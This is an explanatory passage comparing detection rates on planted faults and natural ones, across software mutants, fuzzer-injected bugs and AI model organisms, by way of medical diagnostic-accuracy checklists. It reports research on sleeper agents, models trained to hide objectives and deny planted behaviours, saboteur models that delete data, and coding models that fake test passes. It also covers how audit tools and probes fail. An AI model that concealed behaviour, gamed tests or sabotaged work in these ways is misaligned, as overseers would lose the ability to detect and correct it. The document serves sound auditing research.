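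Just and colleagues also asked whether test suites that detect more mutants are better at detecting real faults. They generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and compared the suites that detected a given real fault with those that didn't. For 182 of the 194 faults they could examine, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the scores counted only mutants in code that both suites reached. Ahmed and colleagues cite two later studies, one at Google, that support the link between mutants and real faults.

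This is good evidence for using mutants to choose between two test suites. It does not show that a suite with a mutation score of 90% will find 90% of real faults, and Just and colleagues explicitly avoid interpreting absolute scores. Other researchers often cite the correlation to justify testing on mutants. *FlyCatcher* (2026) does so for a tool that writes checks to catch errors while a program runs, and reports that the tool detected about five times as many mutants as an earlier tool. The correlation gives some support to that comparison, but a user can't infer from it what share of real errors the tool would catch.

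Another problem with all such collections of real faults is that they contain only faults somebody has found. Just and colleagues could include a fault only if a developer had noticed it, fixed it and written a test for it. If the faults that remain in a program are harder to detect, even a detection rate measured on real faults will be too high for them.

### Injected bugs that were too easy to reach

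In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues found a much larger gap for injected bugs. They studied fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. They ran eight of them on 20 targets for a total of 733,000 processor-hours.

Together, three of the programs had 204 injected bugs and at least 50 previously reported real bugs. The fuzzers found 155 of the injected bugs (76%) and none of the real ones.

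However, zero out of 50 is not a fair detection rate. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory but may not cause a crash, and Bundt and colleagues had not switched on the tool that makes such errors visible. In tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, 17 of the bugs could occur only with settings that the experiment didn't use. People had also been fuzzing some of the programs for years, so the real bugs that were easy to find were probably already gone. Improved versions of two of the fuzzers later found three of the four real bugs in another program, called file, though not in every run.

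Bundt and colleagues attribute the gap to where the injected bugs sit in the program. A fuzzer explores a program one block of code at a time, and it reaches some blocks much sooner than others. The researchers defined the "main path" as the steps between blocks that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. They found that 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from it. The bugs are there because LAVA plants them along the route that a known input already takes, to ensure that they can be triggered.

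The real bugs were further from the main path than the injected ones. In the database program SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the blocks of code that run when the known bugs are triggered. The comparison is clearest in the program `file`, which identifies file types. All 72 injected bugs were within one step of the main path, and the fuzzers found every one. Two of the real bugs could have caused a visible crash, but a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions off the main path to reach them, and none did. Two bugs are a small sample, but their distance from the main path is a plausible reason the fuzzers missed them.

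Where the faults were planted may also explain why Andrews and colleagues got such a different result. Their tool planted mutants throughout each program, including in code that tests rarely reach, whereas LAVA could plant bugs only in code that an input had already reached.

Another weakness of the injected bugs was that many depended on the input containing a particular number that also appeared in the program's code. In one group of experiments, a popular fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs. When the researchers gave it a list of the numbers in each program, it found 655. The list helped so much because of how LAVA makes bugs, so there is little reason to expect a similar improvement on real ones.

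Making the trigger more complicated didn't solve the problem. Some newer injected bugs required three values from the input to satisfy an equation, but several fuzzers set two of the values to 0 or 1, which made the equation easy to satisfy. Bundt and colleagues still think injected bugs are worth using, because they are plentiful and their causes are known. They recommend placing the bugs further from the main path and giving them triggers more like those of real bugs.

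### Measuring the gap directly

Planted faults can therefore be harder to detect than real ones, easier, or about the same, depending on how people make and select them. No general correction will convert a detection rate for planted faults into one for real faults, so researchers have to measure the gap for the kinds of fault and detector they are using, preferably with everything else held constant.

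In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested language models that review code for computer chips on both planted and unplanted faults. He gave 12 models a specification and a piece of code, and asked whether the code was correct. For 42 designs, he had a correct version, a mutant with a planted fault, and a version with a mistake that a code-writing model had made while trying to write the design correctly. Human engineers might make different mistakes from the code-writing model's.

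Across all the models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so a greater tendency to reject code doesn't explain the higher detection rate for mutants. Although the detection rates were close, at 94% and 98%, the odds of detection were about 3.2 times as high for mutants. At the same odds ratio, a detector that found 90% of mutants would find only about 74% of real bugs.

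Mahmud also found errors in his reference standard, which was whether the code failed a simulated test. In six designs from the original set of 120, the supposedly faulty version was equivalent to the correct one and had failed because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to have missed, so he removed them from the main analysis.

A reviewer can also flag a faulty design without correctly identifying the fault. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs in the main set but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so some of its detections were probably luck. Counting only correct explanations would have given a much lower detection rate for the same answers.

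Ahmed and colleagues made a similar comparison for faults in neural networks, using 86 real ones such as mislabelled training data or an unsuitable training objective. They planted some faults before training, by changing the data or the training program, and others afterwards, by altering the trained network. They checked whether the planted and real faults caused mistakes on the same inputs. Their measure of overlap is 1 if two faults are equally likely to cause a mistake on each input, and 0 if they never cause mistakes on the same input. If two faults each reliably caused mistakes on 100 inputs, and 33 of those inputs were the same, their overlap would be about 0.2.

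Faults planted before training resembled the real fault more closely than faults edited into a finished network in 64 of the 86 cases, counting ties in their favour. Even so, the typical overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the type of planted fault. Some of the shortfall probably comes from randomness in training, since two networks with the same fault can make different mistakes. The study measured only resemblance, so it doesn't show whether planted faults in neural networks are easier to detect than real ones. It does suggest that faults introduced through training are better substitutes for real ones than faults edited in afterwards.

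## Deciding which problems the detector must find

How easy or hard a planted fault is to find depends on which real faults it is compared with. Anyone who produces or judges a detection rate should therefore first write down the target mix, which is the proportion of each stratum among the problems the detector needs to find. These proportions are the weights in the sum for overall sensitivity. Nobody knows them exactly for AI models, but even a rough list can show that a trial tested the wrong cases.

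### How medical reviewers check the match

Reviewers of medical test studies commonly use QUADAS-2, a checklist that Whiting and colleagues published in 2011. They first describe the patients the review is about, recording where these patients seek care, what the test is for, what symptoms they have and which tests they have already had. *Methodology checklist*, from NICE, England's health guidance body, lists the three questions they then answer about how each study chose its patients: did it enrol a consecutive or random sample, avoid a case-control design, and avoid inappropriate exclusions? Reviewers judge separately whether the patients match the review question, because even a carefully run study may have enrolled a different kind of patient.

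A study overstates a test's accuracy if it leaves out difficult patients and understates it if it leaves out clear-cut ones. The background document for *QUADAS-2* describes a review of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis, in which studies of patients with confirmed diagnoses reported higher sensitivity than studies that included patients whose diagnosis was still uncertain.

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) updated the checklist in February, and the University of Bristol now recommends the new version. Reviewers using it begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, and they rate each accuracy figure separately instead of rating the whole study. Both changes suit model audits. The ideal trial of an AI detector would take a random sample of the models that companies are about to release and identify every fault in them. Nobody could run it, but describing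 it makes the target mix explicit. Rating figures separately helps because one paper can report a sound detection rate for one behaviour and a misleading rate for another.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is a companion list for the people who write the studies. It sets out 30 items that every report on a test's accuracy should contain, including the intended use of the test, how the researchers found their participants, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other conditions were present in those who did not. The first version, published in 2003, helped only a little. After it appeared, studies reported on average 1.4 more of its items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items for AI systems that diagnose patients, which is a different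 problem from finding faults in AI systems.

The medical questions carry over to a model audit with few changes.

| Question about a medical study | Question about a trial of an AI detector |
|---|---|
| Who will have the test, for what purpose, and after which other tests? | Which models will auditors inspect, what will they decide from the result, and which checks have the models already passed? |
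| Did the study enrol a consecutive or random sample? | Did the researchers test every model they trained, or a selection? |
| Did it avoid a case-control design? | Did the faulty and clean models come from a single pool? |
| Did it avoid inappropriate exclusions? | Did the researchers drop models whose behaviour was too weak or too obvious? |
| How severe was the disease in those who had it? | How many of the faulty models belong to each stratum? |
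| What other conditions did the rest have? | What harmless training had the clean models had? |

Every trial on planted behaviours fails the question about case-control design, because researchers make the faulty models and choose the clean ones separately. Medical case-control studies have the same weakness. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* points out that ordinary clinics often see many more borderline patients than these studies include.

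Studies of language models also exclude both faint and clear-cut cases. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a language model that answered medical questions, and audited only the 163 versions that showed the bias reliably enough. This makes sense when the aim is to have a known right answer, but it removes the faint cases. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless quirks in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They left some of the submarine models out of their main results because the quirk was too easy to guess from ordinary outputs, which is closer to leaving out the clear-cut patients in a diagnostic study.

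### What makes a behaviour easy or hard to find

To sort behaviours into strata, an auditor needs some idea of which features affect detection. An obvious one is the expression rate, how often a model shows the behaviour on prompts that should bring it out. If a model misbehaves on half of such prompts, an auditor who tries 20 of them is almost certain to see it. At an expression rate of 1%, the chance is 18%, and the auditor would need about 300 prompts to reach 95%.

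Those figures apply only when the auditor already knows what to ask about. Many behaviours have a trigger, a context that brings them out, which can be broad or narrow. One of Szablewski's quirks, a preference for Italian dishes, could appear in any conversation about food. One of Wang's biases, towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis, appeared when the patient in a medical question was a woman. If a trigger occurred in one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, a behaviour with an expression rate of 90% would show up in only about one in 1,100. A report that gives the expression rate without the breadth of the trigger can therefore make a well-hidden behaviour look easy to find.

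Models also differ in how much they reveal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across the 56 models in *AuditBench*, which do not confess when an auditor asks directly. A model could go further and disguise its output, or behave well whenever it seems to be under inspection. In Wang's medical models, a black-box auditor did much better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79), though some of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases.

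The remaining features concern where the behaviour came from. A language model first learns from a huge body of text, then goes through further stages that turn it into an assistant, and an unwanted behaviour could come from any of these stages. Researchers usually plant a behaviour afterwards, by fine-tuning the finished model (training it a little more) on examples that are nearly all about that behaviour. A natural problem might instead come from a slight tendency spread through an enormous dataset. Szablewski and colleagues tried to imitate this by altering part of the data in one of a model's original training stages, which often made the planted behaviour harder to find.

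Some white-box methods inspect the differences between a model and an earlier or related version. In a trial on planted behaviours, the earlier version is available and differs little from the test model except for the planted behaviour. A company auditing its next release might have to compare it with a version from before months of training on a wide range of subjects. An outside auditor might have no earlier version.

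How much each feature matters depends on the detector. A low expression rate is a serious obstacle to a method that uses outputs, but perhaps not to one that uses activations on unrelated prompts. Expression rate can't be the only feature that matters, because Szablewski's team matched expression rates closely within each quirk and still found large differences in detection.

### Why planted behaviours may differ from natural ones

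*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives three main reasons to expect fine-tuning on a single narrow subject to affect a model differently from broader training. Narrow training leaves most of the model's behaviour unconstrained, so it can produce odd side effects that broader training would have corrected. The model's internal representations may give the subject too much weight, even in unrelated contexts. And what the model learns may not carry over when the context changes.

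Salience is the main worry for detection rates. Slocum had used synthetic documents to train false facts into models, hoping to test auditing methods on them, and found that the models brought up the facts in only loosely related situations. Two colleagues then used the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words, and found traces of the false fact before anyone had asked a relevant question. New models trained with generic data mixed in still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient. The evidence was informal, but it shows how a planted behaviour could be much easier to detect than we would expect from its expression rate.

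Fragility could have the opposite effect, since an auditor whose prompts differ from the training examples might never see the behaviour. But fragility would help a method that uses further training to bring out what a model is hiding. Cloud and Slocum discuss a study of "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. A researcher on that study replied that, in a simple check, the lock was more fragile in a fine-tuned model than in one trained that way from scratch. The researcher's tentative best guess was that the study had understated by a factor of two to ten how many examples are needed to recover a hidden skill.

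Cloud and Slocum also give cases in which narrow training is the right thing to study. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune its models on their own narrow data and deploy them, so narrowly trained test models belong in the target mix for an audit of those models. A future model that schemed against its developers might also have salient, fragile tendencies, although this is speculation. One commenter objected that all training after the first stage is narrow, even at the leading companies. The reply was that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. This seems right, and it means that the size of the difference will vary between audits.

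### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A target mix is fairly easy to write down for bowel cancer, because doctors agree on the stages and registries record how many patients are at each stage when diagnosed. Follow-up also reveals many of the cases a test missed, although it can take a long time. The *QUADAS-2* document suggests waiting about 10 years to find out which patients with early signs of multiple sclerosis really had it. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of brain scans for multiple sclerosis in which studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity.

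Hidden behaviours in AI models have no agreed stages and no registry. Follow-up is also unreliable, because a behaviour that nobody notices is never counted, and companies may replace the model before anyone notices it. Even the reference standard is often missing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

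A deeper difference is that a model might conceal a problem by changing its behaviour when it recognises an inspection, which a tumour can't do. Advanced cancers are usually both more dangerous and easier to detect, but a model's most dangerous behaviour might be the hardest to detect. An auditor therefore can't rank strata by difficulty using how harmful they are.

A rough order of difficulty is still useful, even without the proportions. Suppose there are three strata, from easiest to hardest, with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and s₃. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be their shares in the trial, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ their shares in the target mix. Then

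measured rate − rate for the target mix = (w₁ − t₁)(s₁ − s₂) + (t₃ − w₃)(s₂ − s₃)

If the trial has a larger share of the easiest cases than the target mix and a smaller share of the hardest, neither term can be negative. The measured rate is then at least as high as the rate for the target mix, and higher if the detector does worse in the harder strata. An auditor can conclude this without knowing any of the three sensitivities or the exact target mix, but can't calculate the size of the error without them.

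The conclusion depends on having the right order for the detector in question. That isn't guaranteed, since Wang and colleagues found that one planted bias was easier to read in the more realistic models and another was harder.

### Three strata for a coding model

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new coding model fakes passing tests. Programmers often check a model's code with automatic tests, and a model can pass them without solving the task, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. A test model learned this and four other ways of cheating in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). The company could divide the possible forms of the problem into three strata by how often the model fakes a pass on tasks too hard for it to solve honestly.

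| Stratum | Share of hard tasks on which the model fakes a pass | What the code looks like | What the model answers when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and open | Over 10% | Expected answers written in plainly | Admits it |
| Occasional | 1% to 10% | Plain to a careful reader, but only in some situations, such as after several failed attempts | Usually admits it |
| Rare and concealed | Under 1% | A shortcut that resembles a real solution | Denies it |

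The boundaries are arbitrary but definite enough for two people to sort most models the same way. The strata don't cover every combination. For example, a model might fake passes often and disguise them well. A company that thinks this is likely should add a fourth stratum instead of counting such a model as frequent and open.

The company next has to estimate how common each stratum is among the faulty models that would reach the audit. Its engineers would probably notice and fix a model that openly faked one pass in five before it got that far, so the target mix should give more weight to occasional problems and to rare, concealed ones. Past incidents can inform the estimate, but they include only the problems that somebody found, so the company would be wise to write down several plausible mixes.

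Suppose a vendor offers the company a detector with a high detection rate, measured on models that researchers trained to fake passes reliably and openly. Nearly all of those models would fall into the first stratum, which is probably the smallest in the company's target mix. The company can tell from this alone that the advertised rate probably overstates how much of that mix the detector would find.

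### Choosing the clean models

The trial also needs models without the problem. The most readily available is the base model, which researchers started from before planting anything, but it is too easy a control, as healthy volunteers are in studies of diagnostic tests.

The problem is extreme in model comparison, because every test model differs from the base model in some way, while the base model doesn't differ from itself. A detector that only detected further training would have 100% sensitivity and specificity in the test, but in use it would raise an alarm on every new model a company made.

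A better control for the coding example is a copy of the base model fine-tuned by the same method, on the same tasks and by the same amount, but with honest solutions. Some controls should also do things that resemble cheating. A program can legitimately contain a list of fixed answers, such as the number of days in each month, and a model may write a temporary placeholder and label it as one. If the detector flags these, the company needs to know before it chooses a cut-off.

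Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in unrelated ways. Wang and colleagues describe a test model that repeated itself in reply to ordinary questions, and a detector could pick out such a model by the damage alone. They recommend comparing each test model with its base model on general knowledge, conversation quality, and how natural its written reasoning and activations are. They acknowledge that these measures are only proxies for realism, and that researchers could train models to score well on them without making the models more realistic.

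The controls also need checking for the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues found their quirks in only 0.02% of unmodified models' responses to unrelated prompts, and attributed even those to evaluation errors. Faking test passes is a less unusual behaviour than mentioning submarines unprompted, and an ordinary coding model may already do it occasionally. If the base model does, the controls probably will too, and some of the detector's apparent false alarms will be correct.

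## Planting behaviours in test models and measuring detection

Faulty models are harder to find than clean ones when setting up a trial. A company that knew of a serious hidden fault in one of its models would normally try to remove it, so natural examples are even scarcer than in software testing.

### Why auditors plant behaviours

Planting a behaviour supplies a known right answer and also makes trials repeatable. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't investigate the same model twice, because after the first attempt they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. An AI agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run it many times with and without a tool to see whether the tool helps.

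A third advantage is that researchers control what they plant. They can plant one behaviour in several ways and see which versions an auditor misses, much as Bigelow's team gave volunteers different doses of the same drug. They can also study faults that nobody has yet seen in practice. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives this as a reason for the company's work on hidden objectives.

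These advantages make planted behaviours, like software mutants, better for comparing two tools than for predicting how many natural problems either will find.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

AuditBench, the collection of 56 test models mentioned earlier, illustrates the usual procedure. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and trained it to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They planted each behaviour in two ways.

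In transcript training, a model learns from conversations that show the behaviour. The team told a version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to play PRISM-4, a model that has the behaviour but denies it. Another model invented 3,000 scenarios, including some borderline ones where the behaviour should not appear, and held a short conversation with Claude about each. The team then trained Llama to imitate Claude's replies. They also included 3,000 ordinary conversations in the training data so that Llama would behave normally most of the time.

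In document training, a model learns from texts about the behaviour. A language model wrote a fictional account, containing about ten key facts, of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4. A second model turned the account into 40,000 documents. After training on them, Llama showed the behaviour when its instructions said it was PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked. That would make an audit too easy, since a model with a dangerous goal might well conceal it. The team therefore trained the models not to confess. They used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, sometimes by prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply). Another model then rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing.

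The team used these rewritten replies in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate them. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference training that uses examples labelled good or bad, it learned to favour them and avoid the original confessions. Models trained with KTO confessed less often. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on transcripts.

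Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models. The planting methods overlapped somewhat, because the training against confession also included 1,000 conversations showing the behaviour, to keep it from fading. Even the document-trained models had therefore learned from some demonstrations.

Planting can also introduce faults by accident. In the first version of the KTO models, an average of 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The models learned to follow their own replies with an invented user message. When the team scanned 11,060 investigations for behaviours they had not planted, they found this one in about a fifth, almost all on KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. A targeted check had flagged 66% of the worst-affected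 model's replies for this fault, and after the correction it flagged 0.6%.

### Two early results

Anthropic's "sleeper agents" are models that behave well until a particular cue appears. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes when it gives 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes an attempt to predict from the activations alone whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour.

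They recorded the model's activations on two very short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. Neither text mentioned code or the year, but a dangerous prompt scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time.

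The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and tried 1,000 random directions for comparison. Most did badly, but the best reached 95.3%. The method seemed to work because the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was very prominent in the model's activations. Anthropic thought the planting process might have caused this, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show anything similar. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test model may have been too simple.

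In a rough calculation that assumes the scores of safe and dangerous prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, a figure of 99.3% puts their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The probe would then catch about 97% of dangerous prompts with a cut-off that passed 95% of safe ones. If a natural behaviour produced half that gap, the same cut-off would catch only 54%.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, in which four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model was a version of Claude whose objective was to score well with the automated raters used in training, even when people would have preferred something else. It had learned 52 invented biases of these raters, such as favouring chocolate in any recipe, and further training had taught it to hide its objective. According to VentureBeat,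 the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective, while the fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

All four teams examined the same model, so their results can't be read as a 75% detection rate. They suggest that access matters, but don't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the data. The data may have helped a great deal, because Marks and his colleagues had planted the objective partly with documents that described the biases. If a problem arose naturally, the training data might contain no such description of it.

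Marks told VentureBeat that his team could probably catch all current cases of this kind, but that this might change. A test with one planted objective is weak evidence that they could catch all current cases. Hubinger was more cautious and said that finding models' hidden goals was still very much an open problem.

Later in 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They tried two techniques that had worked on the original model. Making the original model write the user's next message had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person had done so in 11.4%. On the new model, both rates were close to zero.

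The replication took only 100 samples with each technique. A technique that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of never working in 100 samples, so the drop from 1.2% could be chance, but the drop from 11.4% could not. The two models had different starting points and somewhat different training, so it is hard to say which difference made the second one more secretive.

### How AuditBench measures success

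AuditBench, released in February 2026, made it possible to compare many test models systematically. Some of its 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, but others need a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes the expected answers into its code when a programming problem is impossible.

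The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model acting as an agent. It questions a test model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then narrows its findings to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model checks the guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

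The default agent could only talk to the test model and set its instructions. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. Some of their overall success rates are listed below.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (default agent) | | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | A second model writes up to 100 openings of ordinary text, and the test model continues them | 58.0% |
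| Batch user sampling | A second model sets up varied conversations, and the test model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | A second model writes varied questions and the first words of the replies | 51.6% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling alone | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
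| Honesty steering | The tool alters the activations to push the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The batch tools use the same techniques as their simpler versions, so the gain of 17 to 23 percentage points came from how the agent used them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never tried it. A detection rate in AuditBench therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. A more capable agent might get much more from the simple tools, which could change the ranking.

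Tools can also mislead the agent. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up. In other cases the agent had the evidence but couldn't interpret it. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often label, found features about competitive programming in the model that wrote expected answers into its code. In response, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

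Overall rates also hide large differences between behaviours. Each tool had 64 runs per behaviour. The default agent found that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals in 60 runs, but found that a model deferred to users who were wrong in only 17. With the Petri transcripts, it found the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41. Someone worried mainly about deference would therefore prefer Petri, even though its overall success rate was lower.

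### The same behaviours, planted differently

The most useful comparison in AuditBench is between the four groups of models, because each group contains the same 14 behaviours. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO.

The choice of group of test models can change whether a tool seems worth using. The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. These tools raised average success from the default agent's 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training, but lowered it on both groups of KTO models.

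| Planting method | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with the default agent | Success with batch text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | About the same | About 31%, averaged over both transcript groups |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower | (included in the average above) |

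The best tool in the benchmark found about 85% of the behaviours planted with documents and 31% of those planted with transcripts. The 31% follows from the overall rate of 58.0%, since the four groups are the same size. That overall rate applies only to a mix in which half of the models learned from documents.

The gap may be so large because document training teaches a model to produce texts about its own behaviour, and text completion prompts it to produce text. The tool may be recovering the documents themselves. Few natural problems would come with 40,000 documents describing them, so the 31% is probably the better guide for an auditor looking for natural problems, though it too comes from planted ones.

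The ranking of the tools also changed. Most tools helped on document-trained models with supervised training. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 did worse than the default agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who used only one of these groups might conclude that looking inside a model helps an auditor or hinders one, depending on the group.

This is a spectrum effect like those in medicine. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models were all trained in one way could create false confidence in tools that fail on models that are harder to audit. Since nobody knows which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, they recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

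The comparison doesn't fully explain why the groups differ. The team tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama did. But the team didn't match how often models in the four groups showed their behaviours, so some models may have been easier to audit because they misbehaved more often. The next section covers trials that matched these rates.

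The team also tuned settings such as steering strength on 12 of the models, all with supervised training against confession. These 12 make up nearly half of the models with that training, and they are included in the final results. The white-box tools may therefore have done better on those groups partly because of this tuning. If so, the fall in success on KTO models shows what can happen when a tool is applied to models that its developers did not use during development.

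The default agent, which needed no such tuning, was less affected by the training against confession. Its success rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 37% on the two groups with supervised training and 34% on the two with KTO. Training a model not to confess seems to have weakened the white-box tools more than it weakened ordinary conversation, which can expose behaviours such as flattery without a confession.

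*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train models to report what they learned in fine-tuning, and claims better results on AuditBench than all the white-box and black-box methods. The training examples covered different behaviours from those in the benchmark, which makes the result more convincing.

For this kind of self-report, the planting method may matter much less. *WaXup* (2026) tests a refinement on smaller versions of the AuditBench models, built on Qwen 3 14B. The refinement raised the rate at which models described their hidden behaviour by 5.1 and 7.3 percentage points in the two transcript-trained groups, and by 3.7 points in the document-trained group with supervised training. The relative gains imply that all three groups started between about 17% and 20% and ended between 23% and 24%. Self-report therefore worked about equally well on all three groups, whereas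 results for batch text completion differed by more than 50 points between planting methods.

### Trials with and without clean models

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure specificity. The agent's instructions state that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour and that the agent should keep looking, whereas in practice an auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find.

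Allowing ten guesses also makes it easier to be right by chance. An agent that always guessed flattery, deference, self-promotion and a few other common faults would be right about some of the models without examining them. Researchers could measure this by running the same agent on untrained Llama and counting how often its guesses matched each of the 14 behaviours. The difference between that rate and the measured one would show how much the investigation contributed.

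The test can also err in the opposite direction. Llama had some odd behaviours before anyone planted any, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. The agent gets no credit for reporting one of these, even if it is a real fault.

A smaller trial at Anthropic did include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They added two harmless versions that had also received extra training. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit, with the help of an automated auditing agent.

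The agent's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

The choice of clean models had a large effect on the automated result. Both clean models misbehaved more than the Claude model that Anthropic had released to the public, so their average scores were close to those of two of the saboteurs. The agent caught only one of the three saboteurs, but Treutlein and colleagues say all three would have stood out if they had been compared with the public model.

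The harder controls made the test more informative, but the saboteurs were still fairly easy cases. All of them sometimes did obvious damage, including in some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A model that worked only a little badly, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to detect.

Some of the auditing techniques may also have worked only because of how the team planted the sabotage. The models sometimes stated their intent openly in prefilled replies and private reasoning, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic saboteurs might not do this. They don't think the audit depended on such statements, since Bowman also found sabotage in the actions of all three models.

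Sheshadri and colleagues similarly worry that narrow fine-tuning may have made AuditBench's behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Their main results also come from a single base model, and they think further work on the tools could improve the success rates. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, argues that the field needs more natural test models.

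## Checking what the planting method does to detectability

If fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a behaviour easier to find, it may be because the training leaves other traces in the model. A detector might, for example, respond to the subject of the training data and not to the behaviour. It would then do well on test models and badly on a model that acquired the behaviour in some other way. Several recent studies of the by-products of planting suggest that it can make a behaviour either easier or harder to find.

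### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a by-product strong enough to appear even on text unrelated to the planted behaviour. They ran each test model and its original version on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the test model's, then averaged the differences over all the passages. Any difference that remains after averaging over so many unrelated passages is present on almost any text.

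They interpreted this average difference in two ways. First, they decoded it into words using the logit lens and a similar method called Patchscope, which inserts the difference into the model while it is repeating words, then records the word it produces next. Second, they steered the test model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

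Minder and colleagues gave the decoded words and steered replies to an agent built on GPT-5, and in some runs also let it query the models. They tested this on 33 models. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

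| What the agent had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or higher) | Details found (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Trace only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts, no trace | 39% | 1% |

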